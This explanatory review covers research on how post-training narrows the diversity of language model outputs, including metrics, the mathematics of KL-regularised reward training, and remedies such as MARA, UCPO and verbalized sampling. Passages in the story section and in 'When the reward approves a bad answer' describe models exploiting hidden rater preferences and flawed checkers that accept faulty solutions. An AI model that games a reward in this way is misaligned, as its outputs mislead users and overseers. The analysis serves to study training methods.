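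Long reasoning might push a model towards one answer, so the researchers also ran the Think models with reasoning switched off. They concluded that this did not restore diversity, and their figures support this on most tasks. Summarising Reddit posts was an exception. With reasoning off, the final Think model's embedding distance on this task doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries also got worse, and the share that a judge preferred to a human-written reference fell from 38% to 12.5%.

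The four measures give the most clearly conflicting results for stories. The next table shows the results for creative writing prompts and the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model acting as judge, chose each model's story over the base model's.

| | Base | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero (six versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.29–0.40 |
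| Embedding distance | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.52–0.55 |
| Contradiction score | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 1.14–1.16 |
| Vendi score, out of 16 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.7–7.0 |
| Preferred to the base model | – | 97.3% | 97.3% | 49–55% |

Training made the stories less diverse as measured by embeddings, with sixteen stories from either assistant equivalent to fewer than three different ones. Counting only word sequences gives the opposite result, with diversity more than tripling. Think's contradiction score hardly changed, so its stories still described incompatible events while resembling each other in other respects.

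The win rate is just as incomplete, because the judge read two stories at a time and could not mark a story down for having the same plot as the other fifteen. A person who wants one story is probably better off with Think or Instruct than with the base model, but a teacher who wants thirty different stories for a class may not be.

On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial subjects, the embedding distance fell by 78% in both lines. Think's answers still tended to contradict each other, with a score of 1.04, while Instruct's score fell to 0.95. The researchers could not tell whether Think was expressing several points of view or was just inconsistent. None of the four measures shows which opinions were lost.

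### Errors removed and good answers lost

Karouzos and colleagues wanted to separate the loss of errors from the loss of good answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, they calculated the embedding distance once for all 16 samples and once for the correct ones alone. Correcting errors does not explain the share of the fall that also appears among the correct answers.

In an invented example, a maths problem has two good methods, and a pair of answers scores 0 if they are alike and 1 if they differ. The base model gets 8 of its 16 samples right, four with each method, and makes a different mistake in each of the other eight. Only 12 of the 120 pairs are alike, so the average score for all answers is 108/120, or 0.90. Among the eight correct answers, 16 of the 28 pairs differ, so their average is 0.57. The table compares these scores with two possible results of training.

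| | Correct samples | Split between the methods | Score, all answers | Score, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 | 4 and 4 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Trained model that keeps both methods | 16 | 8 and 8 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Trained model that keeps one method | 16 | 16 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both trained models are always right, and both look less diverse than the base model. For the model that keeps both methods, the diversity score falls by 0.37 across all answers but by only 0.04 across correct answers, about a tenth as much. Even that small fall is an effect of comparing 16 correct answers instead of eight. For the model that keeps a single method, the score falls by 0.90 across all answers and by 0.57 across correct answers, 63% as much.

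Karouzos and colleagues used this method to arrive at 83.4% for the instructions in IFEval, 57% to 64% for maths, and 38% for the short programs in MBPP. On HumanEval, another set of programming problems, less than 10% persisted. An instruction such as "write a poem without commas" has many correct responses, so a model can lose a lot of variety among them, whereas a short programming problem has more wrong answers than right ones.

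The exact shares are uncertain. The average distances in the paper's appendix imply 91% to 95% for IFEval and 62% to 65% for MBPP, depending on the line. IFEval's share is still much higher, but on these figures most of the loss on MBPP was also narrowing among working programs. HumanEval is a clearer case of diversity falling because errors were removed. The base model's average distance was 0.411 for all programs and 0.123 for correct ones, while the final Instruct model's was 0.093 and 0.091.

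The comparison has another weakness, because the distance between correct programs can be measured only on problems where a model wrote at least two. Only 18% of the base model's attempts at HumanEval problems were correct, so its average for correct programs may come from fewer and easier problems than the trained models' average.

Losing variety among correct answers makes it less useful to sample a model many times. One common technique is to take the most frequent of 16 answers. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but it raised Think's by only 0.4 percentage points, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time.

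A fairer comparison uses two models with the same accuracy. On algebra problems, the RL-Zero version trained on maths and the Think model without its reasoning were each right about 49% of the time, but the RL-Zero version had about twice the diversity among its correct answers. Voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. It also found a correct answer within 16 attempts on 79% of the problems, compared with 68% for Think. Voting doesn't help when a model's most frequent answer is wrong. It made every model less accurate on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

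### The case that little of value was lost

Shypula and colleagues argue that diversity has limited practical value unless the outputs are good, and they build this into the measure itself. They rewrote 108 competitive programming problems as open-ended tasks that specify the input but not what the program should do with it. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs count as the same if they return the same outputs on every test, however different their code looks. The simplest form of their measure, effective semantic diversity, is

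number of different valid programs / number of programs sampled

Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, and 10 of them run, each doing something different. A preference-tuned model also writes 100 programs, and 80 of them run, but they do only 40 different things. The tuned model repeats itself more, yet it gives the user 40 different working programs instead of 10. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in Llama models and their descendants, with up to 70 billion parameters. The tuned models also scored higher on 100 creative writing prompts, where a language model rated both quality and similarity.

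The result for code needs some care because it uses a second version of the measure, which compares programs in pairs. A pair scores 0 if both programs are invalid or if both are valid and do the same thing, and 1 otherwise, so a valid program and an invalid one count as fully different. A model that writes the same valid program eight times and fails eight times would score 0.53, while one that writes that program 16 times would score 0. The version for creative writing avoids this problem because it multiplies the difference between two texts by the quality of both.

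In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) offer another reason why a fall in measured diversity can be harmless. ("Overton" refers to the range of opinions a society treats as reasonable.) They argue that aligned models suppress irrelevant and unhelpful content and combine the information that a base model spreads over many responses into one long response. To compare the positions that responses took, they had a language model label each response to a question as yes, no, both or other.

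Suppose a base model answers yes in eight of 16 samples and no in the other eight, while an aligned model explains both sides in all 16. The entropy of the labels (yes, no or both) falls from 1 bit to 0, but each reader now sees two positions instead of one. This may well be an improvement for contested questions, and a developer can check for it by counting positions within each answer as well as across answers.

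Karouzos and colleagues think both sides of the dispute are partly right, and that how right each is depends on the task. The arguments about quality and merging are strongest where a program can identify the errors or where one answer has room for several views. They are much weaker for fiction, because a sad ending is not a mistake and a writer cannot combine a comedy and a tragedy into one story the way they can present two opinions in one essay.

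### Stories that keep the same shape

In fiction, too, a repair can succeed on the usual measures of diversity while the problem remains. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) examines two features that word counts and embeddings can miss, a story's emotional arc (how its mood rises and falls) and its type of opening. Diversity in both collapsed even in models trained with methods designed to preserve it. A preliminary diagnosis is that the training signal contained hidden preferences, which the model learned to exploit and training then amplified. For example, if raters slightly favour stories that end in hope, a model may learn to end every story that way while varying the names, places and wording.

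This is evidence against the view that the loss is mostly quality control, since raters' mild preference for one kind of arc does not make the others bad. It also means that a developer who adds a diversity constraint cannot judge whether it worked by the quantity the constraint rewards, and should check a feature of the outputs that was not used in training.

Larger models do not seem to prevent the loss of diversity. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), researchers asked models from several families for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Stories from instruction-tuned models varied less in meaning than stories from base models, and those from larger tuned models mostly varied less than those from smaller ones. The gap between tuned and base models remained even when the researchers asked for several different stories in one request.

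Most of these studies treat the base model as the standard, so they don't show how varied human writing is. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared models with people directly. They cut off human-written stories at four points and had versions of an earlier 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, one from each stage of its training, continue them. The stories included 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a site where anyone can publish.

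One of the paper's measures tracks how a story moves between topics. It takes the distances between the embeddings of consecutive sentences and divides their standard deviation by their mean. The result is high when a writer stays with one subject for a while and then changes it abruptly, and low when every step is about the same size. For the *New Yorker* stories it averaged about 0.105. The base model's continuations were 8% below that, the SFT model's 15% below, and the fully trained model's about 22% below. Conflict and surprise also became less common, neutral sentences became more common, and differences in style between the three kinds of story shrank by more than 90%.

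Some of the drop in diversity from the base model to SFT may come from the prompts, because the base model was given only the unfinished story, while the later models were also told to continue it. The human comparison still changes what a developer should aim for, because on this measure the base model's stories were already less diverse than those of the people it was imitating. A constraint that restored all of the base model's diversity would therefore not bring the stories up to the human level.

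## Why reward training narrows outputs, and how changing its objective helps

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under common settings, training often fails to produce diverse outputs even when it succeeds completely at its objective. Developers often treat mode collapse as a fault in how training ran, and respond with more exploration or different settings.

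### The distribution that training aims for

As set out earlier, reward training with a KL penalty maximises the average of r(y) − β log [p(y) / q(y)] over the model's own answers (p is the trained model's probability and q the reference model's). The distribution that maximises it has an exact formula:

p\*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of q(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Logarithms in this section are natural.) To prove the formula, rearrange it to give r(y) in terms of p\*(y), then substitute the result into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

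β log Z − β KL(p, p\*)

Training cannot change Z, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when p equals p\*, so the objective is highest when the model's distribution is p\*. Reward training with a KL penalty therefore pushes the model to match a target distribution, much as supervised fine-tuning does, but its target comes from the reward and the reference model instead of from a set of examples.

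Dividing the formula for one answer, a, by the formula for another, b, removes Z:

p\*(a) / p\*(b) = [q(a) / q(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)] / β)

This ratio shows two separate causes of collapse. One is that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to tell two jokes, and one scores 0.1 higher. At β = 0.1, the optimum makes that joke 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.01 it is about 22,000 times as likely, and at β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the ratio has 44 digits. The formula amplifies the gap by the same amount whether it comes from a better joke, noise in the reward model, or raters' slight taste for typical text.

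The other cause appears when rewards are equal, as they are for correct answers in RLVR. The exponential is then 1, so the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose a maths problem has two good methods, and the reference model uses one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. The remaining 68% of its answers are wrong. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the optimum is as follows.

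| | Common method | Rare method | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 2% | 68% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 52.6% | 3.5% | 43.9% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 93.7% | 6.2% | 0.01% |

The common method is 15 times as likely as the rare one in every row, so the optimum here preserves an existing imbalance and does not create one. The rare method becomes three times as likely as before, because some of the probability of wrong answers moves to it. But a user who samples ten correct solutions will still usually see at most one that uses the rare method.

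### Why the KL penalty protects diversity poorly

The table also shows why raising β does not solve the problem. A strong penalty keeps the errors along with the good answers, and no penalty strength makes the two methods more equal.

When answers differ in both reward and familiarity, β mainly determines which is more likely at the optimum. In one of the paper's simulations, an answer with a reward of 0.75 had a reference probability of about 1.7%, and one with a reward of 1 had about 0.26%. The two are equally likely at the optimum only when β is about 0.13. The more familiar answer is more likely above that value, but as β falls below it, the higher-reward answer becomes more likely, by a factor of about ten billion at β = 0.01. With three or more good answers, usually no value of β makes them all equally likely.

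Developers also have not always chosen β with such balances in mind. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the total KL divergence and adjusted β during training to stay near it. This method controls how far the model moves overall, but not which good answers it keeps.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that, with a KL penalty, every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. The paper counts this as avoiding mode collapse, so its conclusion appears to contradict the argument above. But a joke with one chance in 22,000 meets that standard, and hardly any user would ever see it.

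### Reversing the penalty

The usual penalty, reverse KL, stays small when the trained model drops an answer altogether. Forward KL instead averages log [q(y) / p(y)] over the reference model's answers, so it becomes very large if the trained model drops an answer the reference model often produced. Textbooks therefore call reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering", and several researchers have proposed switching to forward KL to keep outputs diverse.

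GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the textbook description comes from cases where the model being fitted is too simple, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to come close to either optimum, so the question is again what the optimum looks like. With a forward KL penalty it is

p\*(y) = β q(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers earn the same reward, their ratio is once more q(a) / q(b), so forward KL does nothing about an imbalance inherited from the reference model.

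It does make a large difference to reward gaps. For the two equally familiar jokes, whose rewards differ by 0.1, the two formulas give these ratios.

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 | 20 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ | 200 |

A ratio of 200 is still a collapse for most purposes, but a much milder one. So, based on the mathematics alone, forward KL should help when rewards vary but not when all correct answers score 1.

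Yet the best evidence for other divergences comes from training where all correct answers do earn the same reward. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries. They tested forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical measure that compares both models with their average. They compared these with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Bird is the dataset they used for training, and Spider is a different one.

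The table gives greedy accuracy and pass@16. Greedy accuracy is measured on a single answer, in which the model takes the most likely token at every step. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy on sampled answers. Greedy accuracy approximates pass@1.

| | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
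| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

On Bird, forward and reverse KL scored almost the same. On Spider, forward KL scored about six points higher with one answer and five points higher with sixteen. Moving in steps from a divergence closer to reverse KL to one closer to forward KL raised pass@16 on Spider from 80.1% to 83.6%, so the choice of divergence seems to matter. On maths, with a Qwen model and between 8 and 64 attempts per problem, the average was 68.0% for reverse KL, 70.4% for forward KL and 70.7% for Jensen–Shannon.

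These results are compatible with the formula, because the method also changes what the penalty acts on. Li and colleagues applied their forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties only to questions the model could already answer reliably, using correct answers stored from before training. With forward KL, this amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier correct answers alongside the reward training, and the researchers call it rehearsal. It stops the model from forgetting good answers, whereas the penalty in the formula keeps the model close to all of the reference model's answers, good or bad.

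Applying the Jensen–Shannon penalty to all the questions raised pass@16 on Bird to 76.6%, higher than before training, but greedy accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's. A developer who wants to improve pass@16 without losing greedy accuracy should therefore apply the penalty only to questions the model already answers well.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the narrowing to reverse KL. Its method, DMPO, gives each answer in a sampled group a target share proportional to exp(reward/α), where α is an adjustable temperature, and penalises the squared difference between that target and the share the model gives the answer. DMPO averaged 44.5% accuracy across six maths tests, compared with 42.5% for GRPO. The paper does not report pass@k. The gain is weak evidence that the direction of the KL divergence matters, because DMPO also changes the target. It leaves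 out the reference model, so equally rewarded answers in a group get equal shares, and this change alone could account for the improvement.

### Raising the reward of good but unlikely answers

GX-Chen and colleagues change the target deliberately. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), uses the ratio formula backwards, to find the rewards that would make all good answers equally likely. The developer first sets a threshold for what counts as good. Among the good answers in each batch, MARA takes the one that the reference model finds most likely as an anchor, z. Answers below the threshold keep their rewards, while each good answer y receives

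r̄(y) = r(z) + β log [q(z) / q(y)]

The less likely an answer was under the reference model, the larger its bonus. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

q(y) exp(r̄(y)/β) = q(y) × exp(r(z)/β) × q(z) / q(y) = q(z) exp(r(z)/β)

The answer's own reference probability cancels, so every good answer ends up with the same probability.

In the maths example, the common method is the anchor and the rare one is 15 times less likely. At β = 0.1, the rare method gets a bonus of 0.1 × log 15, or 0.27, so its reward is 1.27 instead of 1. The exponential turns that bonus into a factor of 15, which offsets the imbalance, so each method has a probability of almost 50%. At β = 0.01, a bonus of 0.027 has the same effect.

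The threshold acts as a quality gate, a rule that gives credit for diversity only to outputs that are good enough. MARA removes differences in reward above the threshold, so an excellent story becomes as likely as one that barely passes. It also gives equal probability to each text rather than to each idea, so if one proof has a thousand acceptable wordings and another has ten, the first proof becomes a hundred times as likely.

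In the simplest experiment, a small Qwen model had to give either 1 or 2 at random in a set format, and earned a reward of 1 for either number. Without MARA, the model ended up giving only one number in all but one of the training runs, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. With MARA, the model learned the format in many runs and gave both numbers about equally often.

For open-ended requests, the researchers trained an even smaller Qwen model with one reward model and scored it with another. They also counted how many of ten answers were meaningfully different. They added MARA to RLOO, the standard method.

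| | Reward from the second model | Different answers out of 10 | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.0 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 4.0 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.9 | 0.192 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.1 | 0.186 |
| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 4.6 | 0.193 |

Reward improved more clearly than diversity. The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for the number of different answers, so only the forward KL version shows a clear gain in the count, and embedding distance did not improve at all. The results were similar in a drug design test. In one task, MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, but they fell into slightly fewer broad structural groups (59 against 67, with wide error margins). GX-Chen and colleagues did not report pass@1 or pass@k, so their experiments don't show how MARA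 affects performance on problems with checkable answers.

### How training narrows outputs on the way to its target

In the experiment with 1 and 2, both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimum should have kept the starting model's ratio between them. Unless that model already produced almost only 1s, something other than the optimum must have caused the complete collapse to 1s.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* offers one. It considers training that simply maximises the average reward, and derives how the balance between two answers changes at each moment:

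rate of change of log [p(a) / p(b)] = p(a) A(a) − p(b) A(b)

A is the answer's advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. Two correct answers have the same advantage, which is positive as long as the model still makes errors. Training therefore widens the gap between their probabilities, because the model produces the more probable answer more often.

In the maths example, the ratio between the methods starts at 15 to 1. If all wrong answers are treated as one, this equation gives a ratio of about 60 to 1 when errors have fallen to 10%, and about 200 to 1 at 1%. The paper calls collapse inevitable, which is too strong for finite training, because the advantage shrinks as errors disappear, so the drift slows. But much of the narrowing happens while the model is learning to be correct, so a developer cannot wait for high accuracy before protecting diversity.

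The account based on the optimum applies when there is a KL penalty and enough training, because the penalty eventually pulls the ratio back to the reference model's. This account applies when the penalty is very weak or absent, as is now common for reasoning models, because nothing then opposes the drift.

The remedy described earlier divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability. Without a KL penalty, the probabilities end up proportional to the rewards. Three answers with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 end up with probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%. The small gap between the first two rewards no longer matters much, but the poor answer keeps a share that a quality gate would have removed. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, all correct answers become equally likely and wrong ones disappear.

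The paper tested this on puzzles whose valid answers are all known, and measured the share of those answers that appeared in the trained model's samples. For reconstructing 3D shapes from a top view, the share was 90%, compared with 32% for GRPO. For inferring causal networks it was 44% against 16%, and for logical rules 61% against 10%. These gains are much larger than MARA's, though the tasks were designed to have many distinct answers. The paper doesn't report pass@1 or pass@k, and a model could find most of the valid answers while also producing many invalid ones.

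The method's weak point is estimating the probabilities, which it does by counting how often each outcome occurs in a group of samples. On the causal puzzles, it found between 18% and 44% of the valid answers, depending on the group size and a limit on how far rewards could be scaled. Counting also fails when outcomes never repeat exactly, as with essays or images.

In *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026) divide the reward by a measure of how many other samples in the group lie close by, instead of by the count. They tested this in a simulated task with four equally good destinations. GRPO sent every attempt to one of them, while their method sent between 24% and 26% to each. The average reward fell from 6.96 to 4.59, because GRPO kept its attempts close to one reward peak, while the new method also sampled the lower-reward areas around the peaks. The average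 fell because the method aims to sample in proportion to reward, and a model that does this will score lower on average than one that always gives its best answer, unless all the answers it samples are equally good.

### Equal shares among accepted answers

When answers are either right or wrong, a developer can avoid that loss by spreading probability only among the right ones. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) starts from the fact that the usual RLVR reward does not favour using more than one correct method.

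Chance then affects which methods survive. If training samples 16 answers per question, a correct method with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of the groups of answers. In those groups, training reinforces other correct methods but not the missing one, so its share shrinks further.

Their method, UCPO, maximises

log P − τ KL(u, c)

for each question. P is the total probability of correct answers, c is how the model divides that probability among them, and u is an equal division. The setting τ controls the strength of the second term. Since log P is at most 0 and the KL divergence is at least 0, the whole expression is highest when every answer is correct and all correct answers are equally likely.

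In training, this changes how much each correct answer is reinforced. Its weight is

(1 − τ) c(y) + τ / m

where m is the number of correct answers. In the maths example, the common method makes up 94% of correct answers and the rare one 6%, and GRPO would reinforce them in those proportions. With τ = 0.5 the weights become 72% and 28%. An ordinary entropy bonus also favours even division, but it applies to wrong answers as well. Lochab and colleagues prove that equal division is the safest choice if some correct answers might later stop working. If the common method became unusable, a model with the 94% to 6% split would be left with 6% of its correct answers, while one with an even split would keep half.

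They trained three models on competition maths, with no KL penalty. The table gives averages over five sets of problems.

| Starting model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

With UCPO, pass@64 rose by 3.5 to 4.8 points. Pass@1 hardly changed for the two larger models but fell by two points for the smallest, although in theory spreading probability equally among correct answers shouldn't lower pass@1. The largest gain, 13 points for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME exam, amounts to four problems out of 30. On the DeepSeek 7B model, an entropy-based method came within 0.2 points of UCPO's pass@64, but its pass@1 was 1.2 points lower.

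With UCPO, an average of 21.5% of the equations in a correct solution appeared in none of the model's other correct solutions to the same problem, compared with 18.2% with GRPO. This suggests more directly that the model was using more varied reasoning, and not just making luckier guesses over 64 attempts.

Of these methods, UCPO has the best evidence for tasks with checkable answers where users or software will draw many samples. The table gives little reason to use it if each user sees only one answer.

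### When the reward approves a bad answer

Every method in this section uses the reward to determine which answers get a larger share. In UCPO, "correct" means only that the checking program accepted the answer, and in MARA, "good" means only that the score was above a threshold. But a program that checks only the final number will accept a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning, and a reward model may give a high score to a confident falsehood.

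Ordinary training keeps such answers rare if they were rare in the reference model, but equalising removes that protection. Suppose the reference model gives one sound solution 40% of the time and another 10%. It also gives two flawed solutions, each 0.5% of the time, that the checker wrongly accepts. The checker rejects the other 49% of answers. The table shows the optimum when β is small enough that almost all the rejected answers have disappeared.

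| | Common sound solution | Rarer sound solution | Two flawed solutions, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary KL training | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Half of MARA's bonus | 58% | 29% | 13% |
| MARA's full bonus | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Full equalisation raises the share of flawed solutions from 2% to 50%. At β = 0.1, each flawed solution earns a bonus of 0.44, so training rewards it more than either of the sound solutions. UCPO has the same optimum, and so does inverse probability scaling without a KL penalty. Neither measured accuracy nor pass@k would reveal the problem, because both rely on a checker that accepts nearly everything in all three rows.

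An answer's low probability under the reference model can indicate a problem with the answer, and equalising probabilities discards that information. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* similarly warns that greater diversity can preserve undesirable outputs if the reward does not penalise them enough, so developers should combine the method with checks on factual accuracy and harm.

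The middle row of the table shows a compromise that uses half the bonus. It follows from the same formula, although GX-Chen and colleagues tested only the full bonus. Half the bonus changes the ratio between two good answers to its square root. Compared with full equalisation, the rarer sound solution then has a larger share, and the flawed ones have about a quarter as much. Before choosing any strength, a developer should read a sample of the accepted answers that the reference model found least likely, since these will gain the most.

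## Getting variety through prompts and sampling

Changing the reward means retraining the model, and companies that build on someone else's model often can't do that. They can still change the prompt and the sampling settings. Both are easy to try, so it makes sense to find out how much variety these changes recover before training anything.

### What temperature does

At each step, the sampling software can raise every token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token more, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal.

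Suppose a model is about to finish a joke and has three options: the usual punchline, a fresh one that also works, and nonsense.

| Temperature | Usual punchline | Fresh punchline | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 70.3% | 22.2% | 7.4% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes the fresh punchline 2.5 times as likely, but the nonsense 7.4 times as likely. The formula uses only probability, not quality, and raises the least likely option by the largest factor. Over a text with 20 such choices, the chance of avoiding nonsense throughout falls from 82% to 21%. As *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out, human writing isn't the most probable text either, so an unlikely word isn't a fault in itself, but text sampled to be improbable is often defective.

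Developers can limit the damage with a cutoff such as top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total and drops the rest. A total of 95% keeps both punchlines and removes the nonsense at a temperature of 1, but the nonsense stays in at a temperature of 2 because the two punchlines then add up to only 93%. This kind of cutoff can't help when the good alternative is less likely than the bad one.

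### When no temperature is high enough

Jang and colleagues found that some distributions are too concentrated for temperature to matter. When they told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, the two log-probabilities differed by 14.75 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which made A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. Without the instruction the difference was 6.5 nats, so stating the target widened it.

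OpenAI's interface allows temperatures up to 2, at which B would appear about once in 1,600 calls. A 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17, which would also flatten the probabilities across the rest of the vocabulary and make the replies mostly random tokens. Even the smallest gap in the study, 3.75 nats for a 50/30/20 target, would need a temperature of about 7.

GPT-4o showed the same collapse on all six target distributions that included more than one answer. When asked for an even spread over the numbers 1 to 5, it gave the same number in 94.3% of calls. On the five uneven targets, it gave one answer at least 98% of the time. When one prompt asked for 1 in half of the calls, 5 in the other half, and never 2, 3 or 4, the model avoided the excluded numbers but answered 1 in all 200 calls.

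Better instructions did not solve the problem. Jang and colleagues told the model how often it had given each answer, and in another test showed it 20 examples in the right proportions. They also had it pick a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.7. The numbers it picked ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so the rule always gave A.

Having the model write down the probabilities and letting an ordinary program make the draws did work. This was about as accurate as having the model write a list of draws in one call.

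### Verbalized sampling

A joke or a story has no stated distribution to copy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, ask the model to supply one:

1. The prompt asks for several responses, usually five, each with a probability.
2. If the user wants less typical responses, the prompt also sets a limit, such as a probability below 0.10 for each.
3. A program draws one response using the stated probabilities, or the user keeps the whole list.

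In one of the paper's examples, five separate requests for a joke about cars all produced the same pun about a fork in the road. With verbalized sampling, the five jokes were all different.

The model writes the stated probabilities as text, and they may not match the probabilities it would assign if asked for one joke. Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of prompt can reproduce the reference model's distribution, but their proof assumes that the model writes accurate probabilities, which has to be tested by experiment.

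The variety this method can produce is also limited by what the lists contain. If the model wrote the same five jokes in every list, a thousand users who each received one joke picked from a list would see at most five different jokes between them. More variety requires longer lists, or lists that differ from call to call.

### Typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues trace much of the collapse to the people who compare answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this tendency, the reward can be written as

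r(y) = u(y) + α log q(y)

where u(y) is the answer's real quality, q(y) is its probability under the reference model, which stands in for how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty gives probabilities proportional to

q(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

The bias raises the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good answers to the power 1 + α/β. Without the bias, the ratio would stay as it was in the reference model. If one joke starts out three times as likely as an equally good one, it ends up nine times as likely when α equals β, and about 177,000 times as likely when α is ten times β.

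To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in typicality to one above it raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs.

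This is good evidence of a correlation, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Clear writing, for example, may be both more predictable and more helpful. The bias also can't explain every collapse. Raising all the ratios to a power doesn't change which answer is most likely, but Ansari's small Gemma model went from slightly favouring 5 before instruction training to almost always giving 17 afterwards.

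### Results on creative tasks

For poems, stories and jokes, the researchers collected 30 responses to each prompt and measured the average embedding distance between them, as a percentage. This distance was 1.6 to 2.1 times as large with verbalized sampling as with direct prompting. The table shows results for five of the nine models they tested on poems, with quality scored out of 100 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

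| | Diversity, direct | Diversity, verbalized | Quality, direct | Quality, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.4 | 14.8 | 61.1 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 | 15.2 | 68.6 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 | 28.2 | 65.6 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.4 | 28.0 | 48.7 | 41.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.8 | 17.0 | 60.6 | 69.7 |

Zhang and colleagues describe quality as comparable, which is true on average, but it fell by about four to seven points for four of the nine models. The model that gained the most was also the judge. A variant that asks the model to reason before it writes the list scored higher on quality for most models.

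Much of the benefit comes from simply asking for a list. These are the average ratings people gave to pairs of outputs, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | Direct | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for probabilities accounted for most of the gain on poems and stories, but on jokes it added almost nothing to a plain list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent advantage from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, it covered 92.8% of the possibilities if asked only for all the answers, and 87.2% if also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

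### Results on factual questions and safety

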